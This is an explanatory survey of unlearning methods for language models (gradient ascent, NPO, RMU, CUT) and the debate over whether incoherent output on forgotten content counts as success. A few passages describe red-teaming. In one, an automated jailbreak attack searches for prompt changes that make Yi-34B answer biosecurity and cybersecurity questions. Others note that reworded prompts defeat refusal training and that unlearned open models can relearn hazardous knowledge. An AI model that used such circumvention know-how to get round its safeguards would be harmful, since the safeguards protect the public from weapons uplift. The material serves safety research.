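# Whether Incoherent Output on Forgotten Content Counts as Unlearning Success

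## How unlearning makes a language model incoherent

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, the effect of chosen data or knowledge. One reason to do this to language models is that European privacy law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Authors also object to models that can recite their books, and some developers want to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The cleanest method would be to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted text, but for a large model that costs far too much to do on request. Researchers instead train the finished model a little further, in a way meant to undo part of what it learned.

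Many unlearning methods lower the probability of the unwanted text, and the resulting models often answer questions about the forgotten content with whitespace, a single word repeated hundreds of times, or disconnected fragments. This follows fairly directly from the mathematics of the methods. Researchers disagree about whether such output counts as success. Some accept it because it contains nothing unwanted. Others object that a model that had never seen the data would answer in normal sentences, or that the output is useless to the user. Still others think the standard depends on the purpose of the unlearning.

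### Four replies to one question

An unlearning method uses two sets of examples. The forget set contains the examples whose effect on the model should be removed, and the retain set contains examples on which the model should behave as it did before unlearning. A forget prompt asks about the content to be forgotten.

Suppose the forget set contains a biography of an invented novelist, Ilse Varrow, who grew up in Bergen. Before unlearning, the model answers "Bergen" to the question "In which town did Ilse Varrow grow up?" If the unlearning has had any effect, the reply will afterwards be of one of these kinds:

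| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Incoherent output | "town town the the , of of of of" |
| Fabricated answer | "Ilse Varrow grew up in Lisbon, where her parents kept a bakery." |
| Refusal | "I can't answer questions about Ilse Varrow." |
| Reply of a model that never saw the data | "I don't know of a novelist with that name. Ilse is a common name in Germany, so she may have grown up there." |

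Incoherent output is text with no usable meaning, and a fabricated answer is a fluent reply with invented content. The last row is whatever a retrained model, one trained from scratch without the forget set, would have said, so it is defined by its source, while the other rows are defined by their wording. A retrained model may well guess a town, and its reply would then read exactly like a fabrication.

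### Gradient ascent has no stopping point

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the next token in a real text.

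Gradient ascent (GA) runs this procedure backwards on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write the objective as the minimisation of

L_GA(θ) = E[ log π_θ(y | x) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a forget prompt, y is the answer in the forget set, π_θ(y | x) is the probability of that answer given the prompt, and E is the average over the forget set. Minimising log π is equivalent to maximising the loss −log π. In code, this means flipping a sign so that each step adds the gradient of the loss to the weights, whereas ordinary training subtracts it. The rationale is that gradient descent put the text into the model, so gradient ascent should remove it and leave roughly the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced.

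Ordinary training minimizes −log p, which cannot fall below zero, but reversing it means maximizing a loss that has no upper limit. The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 6.9 at p = 0.001, and it grows by another 6.9 each time p shrinks by a further factor of a thousand, so no value of p satisfies the objective.

This matters more because the push grows stronger as unlearning proceeds. The derivative of −log p with respect to the target token's own logit is −(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so a step of gradient ascent lowers that logit in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 0.01 when the model has memorized the text and p = 0.99, 0.5 when p = 0.5, and 0.999 when the answer has almost vanished and p = 0.001.

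Zhang and colleagues attribute what they call catastrophic collapse to this. For a simple classifier, they show that the gradient on an already unlearned example keeps a constant size, so the model can move away from its starting point at a steady speed for as long as training lasts. They ran their experiments on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns biographies of 200 fictitious authors and then has to forget some of them. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to the behaviour of a retrained model at the sixth gradient step and then got drastically worse. Training therefore has to stop at the right moment, but Zhang and colleagues found no discernible pattern in when that moment comes.

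### Where the freed probability goes

The objective contains only the text to avoid, with no term for a good reply or even a grammatical one. Because probabilities must add up to one, any probability the target token loses goes to other tokens, and the objective doesn't specify which ones. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the model can raise the loss either by lowering the target's logit or by raising the logits of other tokens until the target's probability is close to zero.

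At first the probability tends to go to close alternatives. The same derivative explains this, since a step of gradient ascent raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. Suppose that only three tokens can follow "Ilse Varrow grew up in", and that "Bergen" has probability 0.6, "Oslo" 0.3 and "the" 0.1. One ascent step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, lowers "Bergen" to 0.44 and raises "Oslo" to 0.44 and "the" to 0.12.

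Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, observed this pattern in real models and named it the squeezing effect. They sampled many replies from a model before unlearning, grouped them by likelihood, and tracked each group's log-probability during training on TOFU. Under gradient ascent, the most likely alternatives, which were also closest in meaning to the original answers, became more probable at first. Then the aggressive updates severely damaged the model, and the probability of these alternatives fell too. In one example, a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained to forget a question about the professions of an author's parents answered it by repeating the word "always" several hundred times.

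An earlier experiment had shown the same two phases in a model's behavior. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied plain gradient ascent to OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with harmful questions and answers as the forget set. After about 200 batches the loss on the forget set had risen above 60, but the model still gave harmful replies to harmful prompts. These replies stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when the replies in the paper's table of examples consisted of nothing but whitespace. Harmful replies can continue despite a high loss because the loss measures only how improbable the recorded harmful answers have become, and other harmful sentences can remain likely. Yao and colleagues therefore kept training for three to five times as many batches after the loss had risen sharply. They regard nonsense as an acceptable result where no examples of good replies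 exist.

Yao and colleagues do not explain why the model outputs whitespace, but a plausible reason is that harmful answers consist mostly of harmless words. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of all the tokens in the forget set, including "the", "is" and "you", but has little effect on tokens that rarely occur there, such as line breaks and stray foreign characters. A model that can no longer use common words cannot write a sentence on any topic.

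Unlearning can also damage replies to prompts unrelated to the forget set. In another table, Yao and colleagues list a model's replies to ordinary factual questions after about 1,000 batches of plain gradient ascent. Asked which language all people in Europe speak, the model repeated the heading "Answer:" over and over. Another reply was grammatical but false, giving China a population of over 2,000 million. These are a handful of examples from one small model, but the underlying cause is general, since a model uses the same weights for every prompt. *Confess What You Know* (2026) gives a first-order formula for the damage. If g_F is the gradient of the loss on the forget set and g_D is the gradient on some other data, one step of gradient ascent with learning rate η changes the loss on the other data by about η times the inner product of g_F and g_D. When two kinds of text have similar gradients,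 as most English sentences presumably do, raising the loss on one raises it on the other.

Yao and colleagues responded by adding two terms to the objective. One penalises the model for drifting from the original model's predictions on normal prompts. The other trains it to answer forget prompts with irrelevant replies from the normal data, which gives it a crude version of the missing instruction about what to write instead. A simpler method, called gradient difference or GradDiff, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. It helps, but Li, Wang and colleagues note that the ascent term tends to dominate the updates and performance still suffers.

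### A push that fades

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed as a replacement, changes the strength of the push and leaves its direction alone. Let r be the probability of a forget-set answer under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive setting that the researcher chooses. As r falls towards zero this quantity also approaches zero and can go no lower, so the loss has the bound that gradient ascent lacks. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

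W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r = 1 and W = 1, so the two methods take the same step. With β = 1, once an answer is a hundred times less likely than it was at the start, W has dropped to about 0.02 and the example has almost no further influence. Smaller values of β make the weight fade more slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a logistic regression model, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent. Under NPO it grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the drift slows but never stops. In their TOFU experiments, NPO combined with training on the retain set mostly produced fabricated answers, which were fluent and had the right form but the wrong facts. They suspect that training on the retain set preserves grammar and sentence templates while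 NPO removes the particular facts.

But like gradient ascent, NPO does not specify what should replace the answer, and if it stops pushing the answer's probability down early, a close paraphrase can remain likely. Li, Wang and colleagues asked an NPO-trained model what language a fictitious author writes in. It replied "She mainly writes in English", which slightly rewords the answer it was meant to forget.

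### Incoherence by way of the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) also produces word salad, but it does so by changing activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, rather than by changing the output probabilities directly. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed it in *The WMDP Benchmark* to remove hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks.

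For a forget-set text x, RMU minimises

‖h(x) − c·u‖²

where h(x) is the activation at a chosen intermediate layer, u is a random vector of length one that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets how long the target vector is. The numbers in u are uniform random draws between 0 and 1, according to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025). A second term keeps the activations on retain-set text close to those of the original model.

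Unlike the gradient-ascent loss, this one has a minimum, since a squared distance cannot fall below zero. Reaching that minimum is what makes the output incoherent. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes the result as a collapse of the forget set's representations to a single point, so the later layers receive much the same meaningless vector whatever the question. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, work out the consequence, assuming that the unlearning has gone well and every token of a forget-set text lands near the target. The next token then no longer depends on the tokens before it, the logits become close to random, no token gets high confidence, and the model writes nonsense or wrong answers.

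*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 34-billion-parameter model Yi-34B after RMU. Asked about a plague attack, the model began its reply with "The on; Hypothetical, on answer" and ended up repeating the word "Answer". It still gave a sensible reply to a question about clustering algorithms. Plain gradient ascent had also broken OPT-1.3B's answers to ordinary questions, but the second term of RMU's loss preserved Yi-34B's ability to answer, at least for that question.

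The name RMU comes from the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark*. Another version of the paper presents a variant, contrastive unlearn tuning (CUT), with a less arbitrary target. Li, Pan and colleagues feed the original model two prompts, "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by a keyword such as "bioterrorism", and subtract the expert activation from the novice activation. The difference should point from expertise towards ignorance. CUT then trains the model so that its activation on a hazardous text equals the original activation plus a multiple of this difference. Each text has its own target, and the aim is a model that resembles a novice. But when the researchers ran an automated jailbreak attack on a Yi-34B model after CUT, the model produced gibberish.

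### The same methods in 2026

Researchers still use these methods. *Confess What You Know* uses plain gradient ascent as "a representative unlearning baseline". *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares fourteen methods, including GradDiff, NPO and RMU, but treats plain gradient ascent separately because it diverges and the model's general usefulness collapses within tens of steps. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) lists RMU among its main baselines, and *Forget What Comes Next* counts it among the most widely used unlearning methods.

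Several newer methods add the stopping point that gradient ascent lacks. *BLADE* (2026) trains the model towards uncertainty about the next token and sets the gradient to zero once the uncertainty passes a set level. *H2DF* (2026) gives each forgotten text a target range for its loss. Below the range, the method acts like gradient ascent. Within the range, its updates are small, and an optional term lowers the loss if it rises above the range. For news articles, the target is the model's loss on comparable articles outside its training data.

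## The case for accepting incoherent output

Under the least demanding standard, unlearning succeeds if the unwanted content no longer appears. A model that used to recite a novel and now completes the same passages with blank lines meets this standard, even though blank lines are useless. Yao and colleagues argued for this standard in 2023 and applied it to harmful advice, a copyrighted novel and false answers to factual questions.

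### Stopping bad output first

Yao and colleagues assume a developer with little money who has harmful prompts and the harmful replies to them, but no good replies and no other model that could write some. The usual way to train bad behaviour out of a model, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs examples of good replies, which people often have to write by hand. Bad replies are much easier to collect, because users report them and testers can provoke them with largely automated tools. The developer's data doesn't show what a desirable reply would look like, but it does show which replies to avoid, and gradient ascent can lower their probability directly. On this assumption, the best the developer can achieve is a model that stops giving the bad replies.

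The other premise, from Yao and colleagues, is that one harmful reply often does far more damage than many good replies can offset. A user may get hundreds of decent answers and still lose trust in the model after a single appalling one. A developer without the resources to do both should therefore remove harmful replies before teaching good ones, and replacing a harmful reply with nonsense counts as removing it.

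Yao and colleagues limit this ranking to developers with few resources and don't claim that nonsense is good. In an appendix, they write that they would rather a model forget the specific undesirable content than lose its general ability to write coherent text.

Yao and colleagues also reject the retrained model as a reference point, although it was the standard in older work on classifiers. They want the output on forget prompts to differ as much as possible from the unwanted output, regardless of what a retrained model would have written. Their reasons are partly practical, since retraining is expensive and the training corpus is often inaccessible.

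A stronger reason follows from how they choose the forget set, although they don't spell it out. Their harmful examples represent harmfulness in general and need not come from the model's training data. If the model never saw those examples, retraining without them would produce much the same model, harmful replies included. The retrained model can therefore be a useless target for unlearning harmful behaviour.

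That reason does not apply to copyright, where the forget set is a particular book the model learned from, and it is clear what a model trained without the book would be. Yao and colleagues still use the same standard, writing that the output should be unrelated to the protected text and "could be non-readable strings".

### What Yao and colleagues measured

For harmful behaviour, they used a public collection of harmful questions and answers and tested 200 prompts of each kind. A moderation model trained on the same collection classified the replies as harmful or not. For copyright, they trained the models on the first Harry Potter book, to be certain the models had learned it, and then tried to remove it. Each test prompt contained 200 characters of the book. A reply counted as a leak if the model's next 200 characters overlapped with the real text by more than a low threshold.

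They also measured the quality of the replies. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in a reply, so a reply that repeats one word scores close to zero. Fluency is the reply's perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text. Where more than 80% of the generated text repeated a single character, they wrote "NM" ("not meaningful") instead of a fluency score.

The results below are for gradient ascent combined with the term that keeps replies to ordinary prompts close to those of the original model.

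| Forget set | Model | Unwanted replies, before → after | Diversity, before → after | Fluency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | OPT-1.3B | 47% → 1% | 0.787 → 0.118 | NM |
| Harmful answers | OPT-2.7B | 52.5% → 1.5% | 0.823 → 0.206 | NM |
| Harmful answers | Llama 2 7B | 54% → 2% | 0.355 → 0.953 | 1.288 |
| Harry Potter | OPT-1.3B | 15% → 0% | 0.828 → 0.007 | NM |
| Harry Potter | OPT-2.7B | 74% → 0% | 0.819 → 0.007 | NM |
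| Harry Potter | Llama 2 7B | 81% → 0% | 0.667 → 0.007 | NM |

A reply of about 140 identical tokens would score a diversity of 0.007. The effect also extended to prompts outside the forget set. On harmful prompts not used in unlearning, OPT-1.3B's harmful rate fell from 53% to 3%, and on Harry Potter passages held back from unlearning, Llama 2's leak rate again fell from 81% to zero.

Llama 2's replies to harmful prompts are the exception in the table. They contained little repetition and were regular enough to get a fluency score. High diversity doesn't show that the replies made sense, because a string of unrelated words would also score high on diversity.

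Yao and colleagues measured and reported the incoherence. Their tables mark high diversity as better, and they describe it as a sign of informative and helpful output. But they do not count low diversity against the method. They call the repeated characters in the Harry Potter test output "expected" because the model had no examples of a good completion, and they conclude that the method works.

Yao and colleagues' comparison with RLHF also favors gradient ascent only if the harmful rate is the deciding measure and a blank reply is as good as a polite one. On OPT-1.3B, full RLHF left 4% of the replies to the unlearned prompts harmful, against 1% for gradient ascent, and took about fifty times as long. Yao and colleagues present this as better alignment in a fraction of the compute time. However, RLHF's replies had a diversity score of 0.868, compared with 0.118 for gradient ascent.

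### The argument from hazardous knowledge

The case is stronger for hazardous knowledge, because the harm comes from what a user learns. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues are concerned with malicious users who could get expertise they lack from a language model. A novice might use a coding assistant to carry out a cyberattack, for example, or use a model to get past an obstacle in developing a biological weapon. They assume that the attacker reaches the model through its developer's interface and sees only its output, not its internal activations, so an attacker who gets gibberish learns nothing useful.

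Yao and colleagues' premise about harm is also more convincing for dangerous knowledge. They weighed a user's lost trust against the value of good answers, and reasonable developers could disagree about that tradeoff. But a correct answer that helps someone make a weapon could lead to deaths, and very few developers would accept that risk in return for fluent replies on the same topic.

Refusal is a limited safeguard in this setting because a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, and attackers have found many ways to word a prompt so that the refusal fails. Li, Pan and colleagues want a model that has no hazardous knowledge to reveal even when an attack succeeds.

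The researchers tested the unlearning method CUT with an automated attack on Yi-34B that searches for a change to the prompt that will make the model comply. They took one question each from the biosecurity and cybersecurity parts of their benchmark and reworded both slightly so that the original model refused to answer. The attack soon got the answers out of the original model. After unlearning with CUT, the model was still producing gibberish when the researchers stopped the attack after more than seven hours. They read this as "a signal towards the resilience of CUT".

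Yao and colleagues considered nonsense an acceptable drawback. Li, Pan and colleagues treat it as evidence in the method's favour, although the evidence is thin. Their experiment, which they call qualitative, tested one kind of attack on one model with two questions. The attack failed on both, but a different attack or another question might have succeeded.

Under this standard, a virologist doing legitimate work would get the same gibberish as an attacker. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and giving vetted researchers access to the original. That would make incoherent replies easier to accept, provided the developer can reliably check who its customers are.

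### Good replies are no longer scarce

Yao and colleagues' argument depends on the developer having no good replies to train on, but their own paper shows that one fixed reply can be enough. In a further experiment, they trained OPT-1.3B to answer harmful prompts with "I can't assist it." The harmful rate was 1% on the unlearned prompts and 3% on new ones, the same as with gradient ascent alone, while diversity rose from 0.118 to 0.864. The score for replies to ordinary questions also improved slightly. Yao and colleagues mention a simpler solution too, which is to check replies for nonsense and replace any nonsensical ones with a template before the user sees them.

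A single sentence had served as the good reply to every harmful prompt. The premise that one harmful reply outweighs hundreds of good ones may still be true, but it gives no reason to prefer a row of blanks to a refusal if both stop harmful replies equally often.

A fixed refusal doesn't suit every case. A developer might want a different reply for each prompt, such as an original continuation of a story whose next page is under copyright. In 2023 that could have meant paying writers, but language models can now generate these replies cheaply. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) already uses synthetic textbook text as the forget set (the text for the model to forget) for biosecurity, cybersecurity and the Harry Potter novels. Generating acceptable replies should be no harder.

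### Later defenders

Some researchers still accept incoherent output, but they no longer argue that good examples are unavailable. In *OBLIVIATE*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o to pick out the words a model should forget, such as names and places in a novel. They then train the model to give those words zero probability, with two further loss terms to protect its other abilities. They want such aggressive forgetting partly to meet strict legal requirements. They also cite evidence that gentler methods, including NPO, are more vulnerable to membership inference (working out from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data).

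In their limitations section, Xu and colleagues report that the unlearned model sometimes produced gibberish or nothing at all in response to highly sensitive prompts. They write that this "indicates effective unlearning" but does not fully meet standards of fluency, and they put the word "limitation" in quotation marks. They go further than Yao and colleagues by treating a blank reply as a sign that the method has worked. But a blank reply is weak evidence, because a badly damaged model produces blanks too. Xu and colleagues' own results include such a model, produced by plain gradient ascent on the Harry Potter data. It had the lowest fluency score in the comparison, and its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 46% to about 27%.

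*BLADE* deals with that problem more directly by training a model towards uncertainty about the next token. When asked the gender of a fictitious author, the unlearned model replied with broken word fragments, while six of the seven methods in the comparison produced the answer the model was meant to forget. When asked who was arrested for the murders in a Harry Potter novel, it replied "197". *BLADE* calls such replies "a feature of targeted forgetting rather than model corruption", on the grounds that the same model still answers questions about retained material coherently. This argument is better than pointing to the gibberish alone because it can show that the damage is confined to the forgotten topic, but it doesn't establish whether the knowledge itself is gone.

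*BLADE* gives two further reasons. One is that a plausible wrong answer can be worse than an obviously empty one when the topic is private, copyrighted or hazardous. The other is that a developer can easily convert the meaningless tokens into "I don't know" as the model generates its reply. The paper reports no experiment to support the second claim, but it is believable and close to what Yao and colleagues had suggested. It also narrows the defence, because if the developer converts every such reply, users never see the gibberish and the standard applies only to the model's raw output. Anyone who downloads the weights and runs the model without the conversion step will still see it.

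*BLADE* modifies an earlier maximum-entropy method that has no stopping point. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* tried the earlier method in preliminary experiments and left it out of the main comparison because the models lost their fluency.

Other work adopts the standard without arguing for it. *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Arora, Gundavarapu and colleagues, 2024) reused Yao and colleagues' three training terms on OPT-1.3B and OPT-2.7B. The harmful rate fell from 32% to 8% on the smaller model and from 41% to 11% on the larger. For text from *The Lord of the Rings*, similarity to the original fell from 0.67 to 0.01 and from 0.71 to zero, respectively. But Arora and colleagues dropped the diversity and fluency scores that Yao and colleagues had reported for forget prompts. A similarity of zero could mean that the model wrote a different story or repeated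 one character, and their results do not distinguish the two.

The choice of measure can have the same effect in work on hazardous knowledge. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) treats lower accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions as stronger forgetting, and a model doesn't have to write a coherent sentence to score low. *BLADE* uses another language model to judge replies, but the judge scores replies to forget prompts only for leakage and checks writing quality only on retained material, so unreadable replies to forget prompts don't lower the method's combined score.

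Not every evaluation accepts incoherent output. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses a separate judge to flag gibberish, including replies that begin coherently and then turn into nonsense. A coherent refusal or a wrong answer passes. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that an unlearned model should still reply fluently and logically. They point out that a model repeating "always" scores near zero on the usual measures of remembered content, and only appears to have succeeded.

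### Silence and absence

A model that never produces the unwanted content may still have the knowledge. Yao and colleagues take the low rate of harmful output on new prompts as proof that their models had forgotten the concept of harmful behaviour. Other parts of their paper suggest that the models may instead have learned to recognise a type of prompt and produce blank output.

They warn, for instance, that when the forget set and the ordinary data differ in format, a model can learn to choose its output by format alone, without unlearning the concept. They tried to prevent this by matching the formats. Yet in the Harry Potter experiment they count it as a success that the model can tell prompts about the book from other prompts. A model that produces incoherent output whenever it is given a passage from Harry Potter must still be detecting something about the passage. It may be only the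 style or the characters' names, but even that is hard to reconcile with the model having retained nothing from the book.

The clearest example is the experiment on false answers, in which the forget set consisted of wrong answers to deliberately misleading questions. Gradient ascent cut OPT-1.3B's rate of wrong answers from 58.5% to 11%. Yao and colleagues explain that the model could do this without learning any facts, because it only had to learn which kind of question to leave unanswered.

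A defender can reply that the difference doesn't matter if the attacker sees only the output. That is a fair answer within the threat model of Li, Pan and colleagues, but it depends on the developer keeping control of the weights and of any further training. They acknowledge that a model may retain knowledge that doesn't appear in its output, which they looked for with a separate test of its activations, and that CUT does not prevent an open model from relearning hazardous information. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* likewise describes current methods for removing hazardous knowledge as limited, because the removal can be shallow or the knowledge recoverable. If anyone can download a model and train it further, gibberish at release is weak evidence about what the model will write after that training.

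## The case that a forgetful model should look as if it never saw the data

Yao and colleagues rejected the retrained model as a reference point, but older research uses it to define unlearning. Under that definition, a model that answers a question about Ilse Varrow with "town town the the" has failed, because a model that had never read her biography would have written an ordinary sentence.

### The retrained model as a definition

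Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, trace the criterion to Cao and Yang, who coined the term "unlearning" in 2015 and considered a deletion successful if the system then gave the same outputs as if it had never had the deleted example. In 2019 other researchers relaxed "the same" to "similar", taking their definition from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record in its data.

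Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper subtitled *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, state both versions for language models. Training involves chance, since the starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Exact unlearning means that the unlearning procedure produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining without the forget set would. Approximate unlearning allows some distance between the two distributions. In the version that comes from differential privacy, the following must hold for every set S of possible models:

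Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with the two models swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Yoon and colleagues allow the comparison to use the models' replies to a set of prompts instead of their weights.

To apply this to incoherent output, let S be the set of models that answer the question about Ilse Varrow's home town with unreadable text, and suppose that one retrained model in a thousand is in S. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, at most 0.27% of unlearned models may be in S. If gradient ascent produces a model in S 99 times out of 100, the inequality holds only when ε is about 6.9 or more, which guarantees almost nothing.

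The argument depends on the premise that retrained models almost never write gibberish about the missing topic. This is very plausible when the topic is a person or a book. A language model learns grammar from an enormous amount of text, and one biography contributes almost nothing to it, so a model that missed the biography can still write a sentence about its subject. The premise would fail if the forget set were the source of the model's fluency. A model retrained without any Norwegian text would presumably write very bad Norwegian, so broken Norwegian would be the right result for an unlearned model too.

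*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) illustrates the same point with an early experiment on image classifiers. Golatkar and colleagues trained a network to recognise ten celebrities, then tried to make it forget a hundred photographs from one class. A network retrained without those photographs got only 15.3% of them wrong, because it had learned the face from other pictures. On a standard set of everyday images, the figure was 19.3%. Deleting the class from the network's output layer gave an error of 100%, far above the retrained network's, although it could look like excellent forgetting. When Golatkar and colleagues removed every photograph of the person, the retrained network also got 100% wrong. The right error rate on forgotten material therefore depends on what else the model has seen.

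### The Streisand effect

If a model is incoherent on only one topic, users can guess that it was made to forget that topic. Someone who asks about a hundred obscure novelists and gets ninety-nine fluent replies and one string of fragments can guess which novelist asked the developer to delete her data. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

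The term was in use in unlearning research by 2019, when Golatkar and colleagues used it to criticise an earlier proposal that defined forgetting by changes in a model's loss. They argued that this kind of forgetting could make the deleted example more noticeable than before. They wanted the scrubbed network to give an attacker no more information about the forget set than a network never trained on it, whatever the attacker measured.

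Golatkar and colleagues measured entropy, which is how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The original network was very confident about the forget images, and a network retrained without them was less confident. They then fine-tuned the original network on random labels for those images, a crude way to overwrite what it had learned. Its entropy on the images now clustered around the level of pure guessing, unlike the retrained network's. They concluded that a bad unlearning method can reveal more about the forgotten data than the original network did. They tested random labels rather than gradient ascent, but RMU also pushes a language model's predictions on forgotten text towards randomness.

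Later work on classifiers kept the idea. Kurmanji and colleagues warn that an unusually high error on deleted examples can make them identifiable. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (2024) checks for this problem by comparing the classes a model confuses on forgotten images with those it confuses on test images. Somewhat confusingly, it calls the desired match between the two the "Streisand effect".

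Golatkar and colleagues also point out that a procedure that turns every model into the same constant one trivially satisfies their definition. A language model that answered every prompt with whitespace would be useless, but it would give no sign of which topic its developer had removed. The topic is easy to identify when the model is incoherent on it and fluent on everything else, so a method that better confines its damage to the forget set also makes that set more noticeable.

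*BLADE* counts that visibility as an advantage because an evidently empty reply "transparently signals absent knowledge". It is reasonable to want that signal from a reference tool, but a woman who doesn't want anyone to know that the model ever held her records would want to avoid it.

### Reserving the word

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data and judging the result against a model retrained without that data. They think most current work on language models does something else. A request to "forget Stephen King", for example, might cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. The developer has to choose, and that choice is a policy about what the model may say. Retraining cannot settle the choice, because nobody has specified which data to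 leave out.

The other goals would get their own names. Gradient ascent and NPO would count as "output likelihood suppression", and RMU and methods that train a model towards uncertainty as "internal representation obfuscation". Training a model to decline would be "behavioral refusal", replacing one fact with another would be "knowledge editing", and placing filters around an unchanged model would be "inference-time interventions". Under this scheme, incoherent output could count as successful obfuscation, but it could not by itself be evidence of unlearning. The new vocabulary makes claims easier to compare, though a developer still has to decide whether obfuscation is good enough for the purpose.

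Their complaint is about evaluation as much as vocabulary. Most evaluations, they argue, treat a model as having forgotten when it stops producing the reference answer. Researchers measure this by the overlap in words, by similarity in meaning, or by the probability that the model gives to the answer. Yoon and colleagues go through four benchmarks to support the claim:

- TOFU does compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, but some later papers use TOFU without that comparison.
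- MUSE, a benchmark with six criteria, uses a retrained model to check for privacy leakage. For memorised text and facts, it relies on ROUGE-L, a score of word overlap with a reference answer, and treats a lower score as evidence of success.
- RWKU, which tests the removal of knowledge about the real world, has no retrained model.
- WMDP measures accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects and does not correspond to any defined part of the training data.

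This evidence comes from reading influential benchmarks and examples from the literature, not from counting papers. It better supports the claim that the practice is common than the claim that it dominates.

A model retrained without the data will often get part of an answer right, because it can guess from context or because other sources mention the same fact, so its overlap with the reference answer is above zero. A method that drives the overlap to zero by producing incoherent output therefore overshoots the target. Whitespace gets the best possible overlap score, but it is further from the retrained model's output than a mediocre guess would be.

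Besides sounding natural, an unlearned model should lack whatever part of its skill came from the forgotten data, because a model retrained without that data would lack it too. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another company's model, and later has to unlearn them. The model could produce nonsense when given one of those problems and still have the general skill it gained from the solutions. To test for this, an evaluator would need new mathematical problems and a reference model, since the evaluator couldn't tell from replies to the original problems whether the skill was gone.

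### Telling that a model was unlearned

People who worry about detection may be concerned that an outsider could find out whether the developer unlearned anything at all, which topic it removed, or whether a particular text was in the training data. Each of these needs separate evidence because, for example, knowing that a company altered its model does not reveal whose records it deleted.

Chen and colleagues studied whether an outsider can tell that a model has been made to forget something. They used RMU and NPO to remove hazardous knowledge covered by WMDP from four chat models, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B. Before and after applying RMU to Yi-34B, they collected its replies to 3,000 questions from WMDP and 3,000 from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and measured the perplexity of each reply with GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. The distribution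 of perplexity shifted clearly on the WMDP questions, but the distributions before and after RMU were indistinguishable on the MMLU questions.

They then trained a classifier for each model. They collected replies from the original and the unlearned version to 2,900 WMDP questions and 2,900 MMLU questions, converted each reply into a vector with a text encoder called LLM2Vec, and trained the encoder together with a small neural network to predict which version had written it. The test used 355 new questions from each source, plus 355 from UltraChat, a collection of general chat prompts. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the accuracies from text alone:

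| Model | RMU, WMDP | RMU, MMLU | RMU, UltraChat | NPO, lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% | 99.4% |
| Yi-34B | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 98.9% |

The high accuracy for RMU on WMDP questions is expected when one of the two versions writes gibberish. On unrelated questions, accuracy depends heavily on the model. The classifier was close to chance on Zephyr-7B and almost always right about Yi-34B on MMLU. Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models, but they tested only four models, from different families, and tuned RMU separately for each. On unrelated questions, unlearning was also slightly easier to detect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

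The near-perfect detection of NPO models may be due more to how far these particular runs took unlearning than to the method in general. After NPO, Yi-34B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 72% to 42%, compared with 71% after RMU. The NPO model also answered a harmless question about health policy with a string of reserved tokens that have no meaning in text. A classifier doesn't need a subtle trace to detect a model in that condition. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on TOFU, by contrast, NPO combined with training on the retain set mostly produced fluent fabrications.

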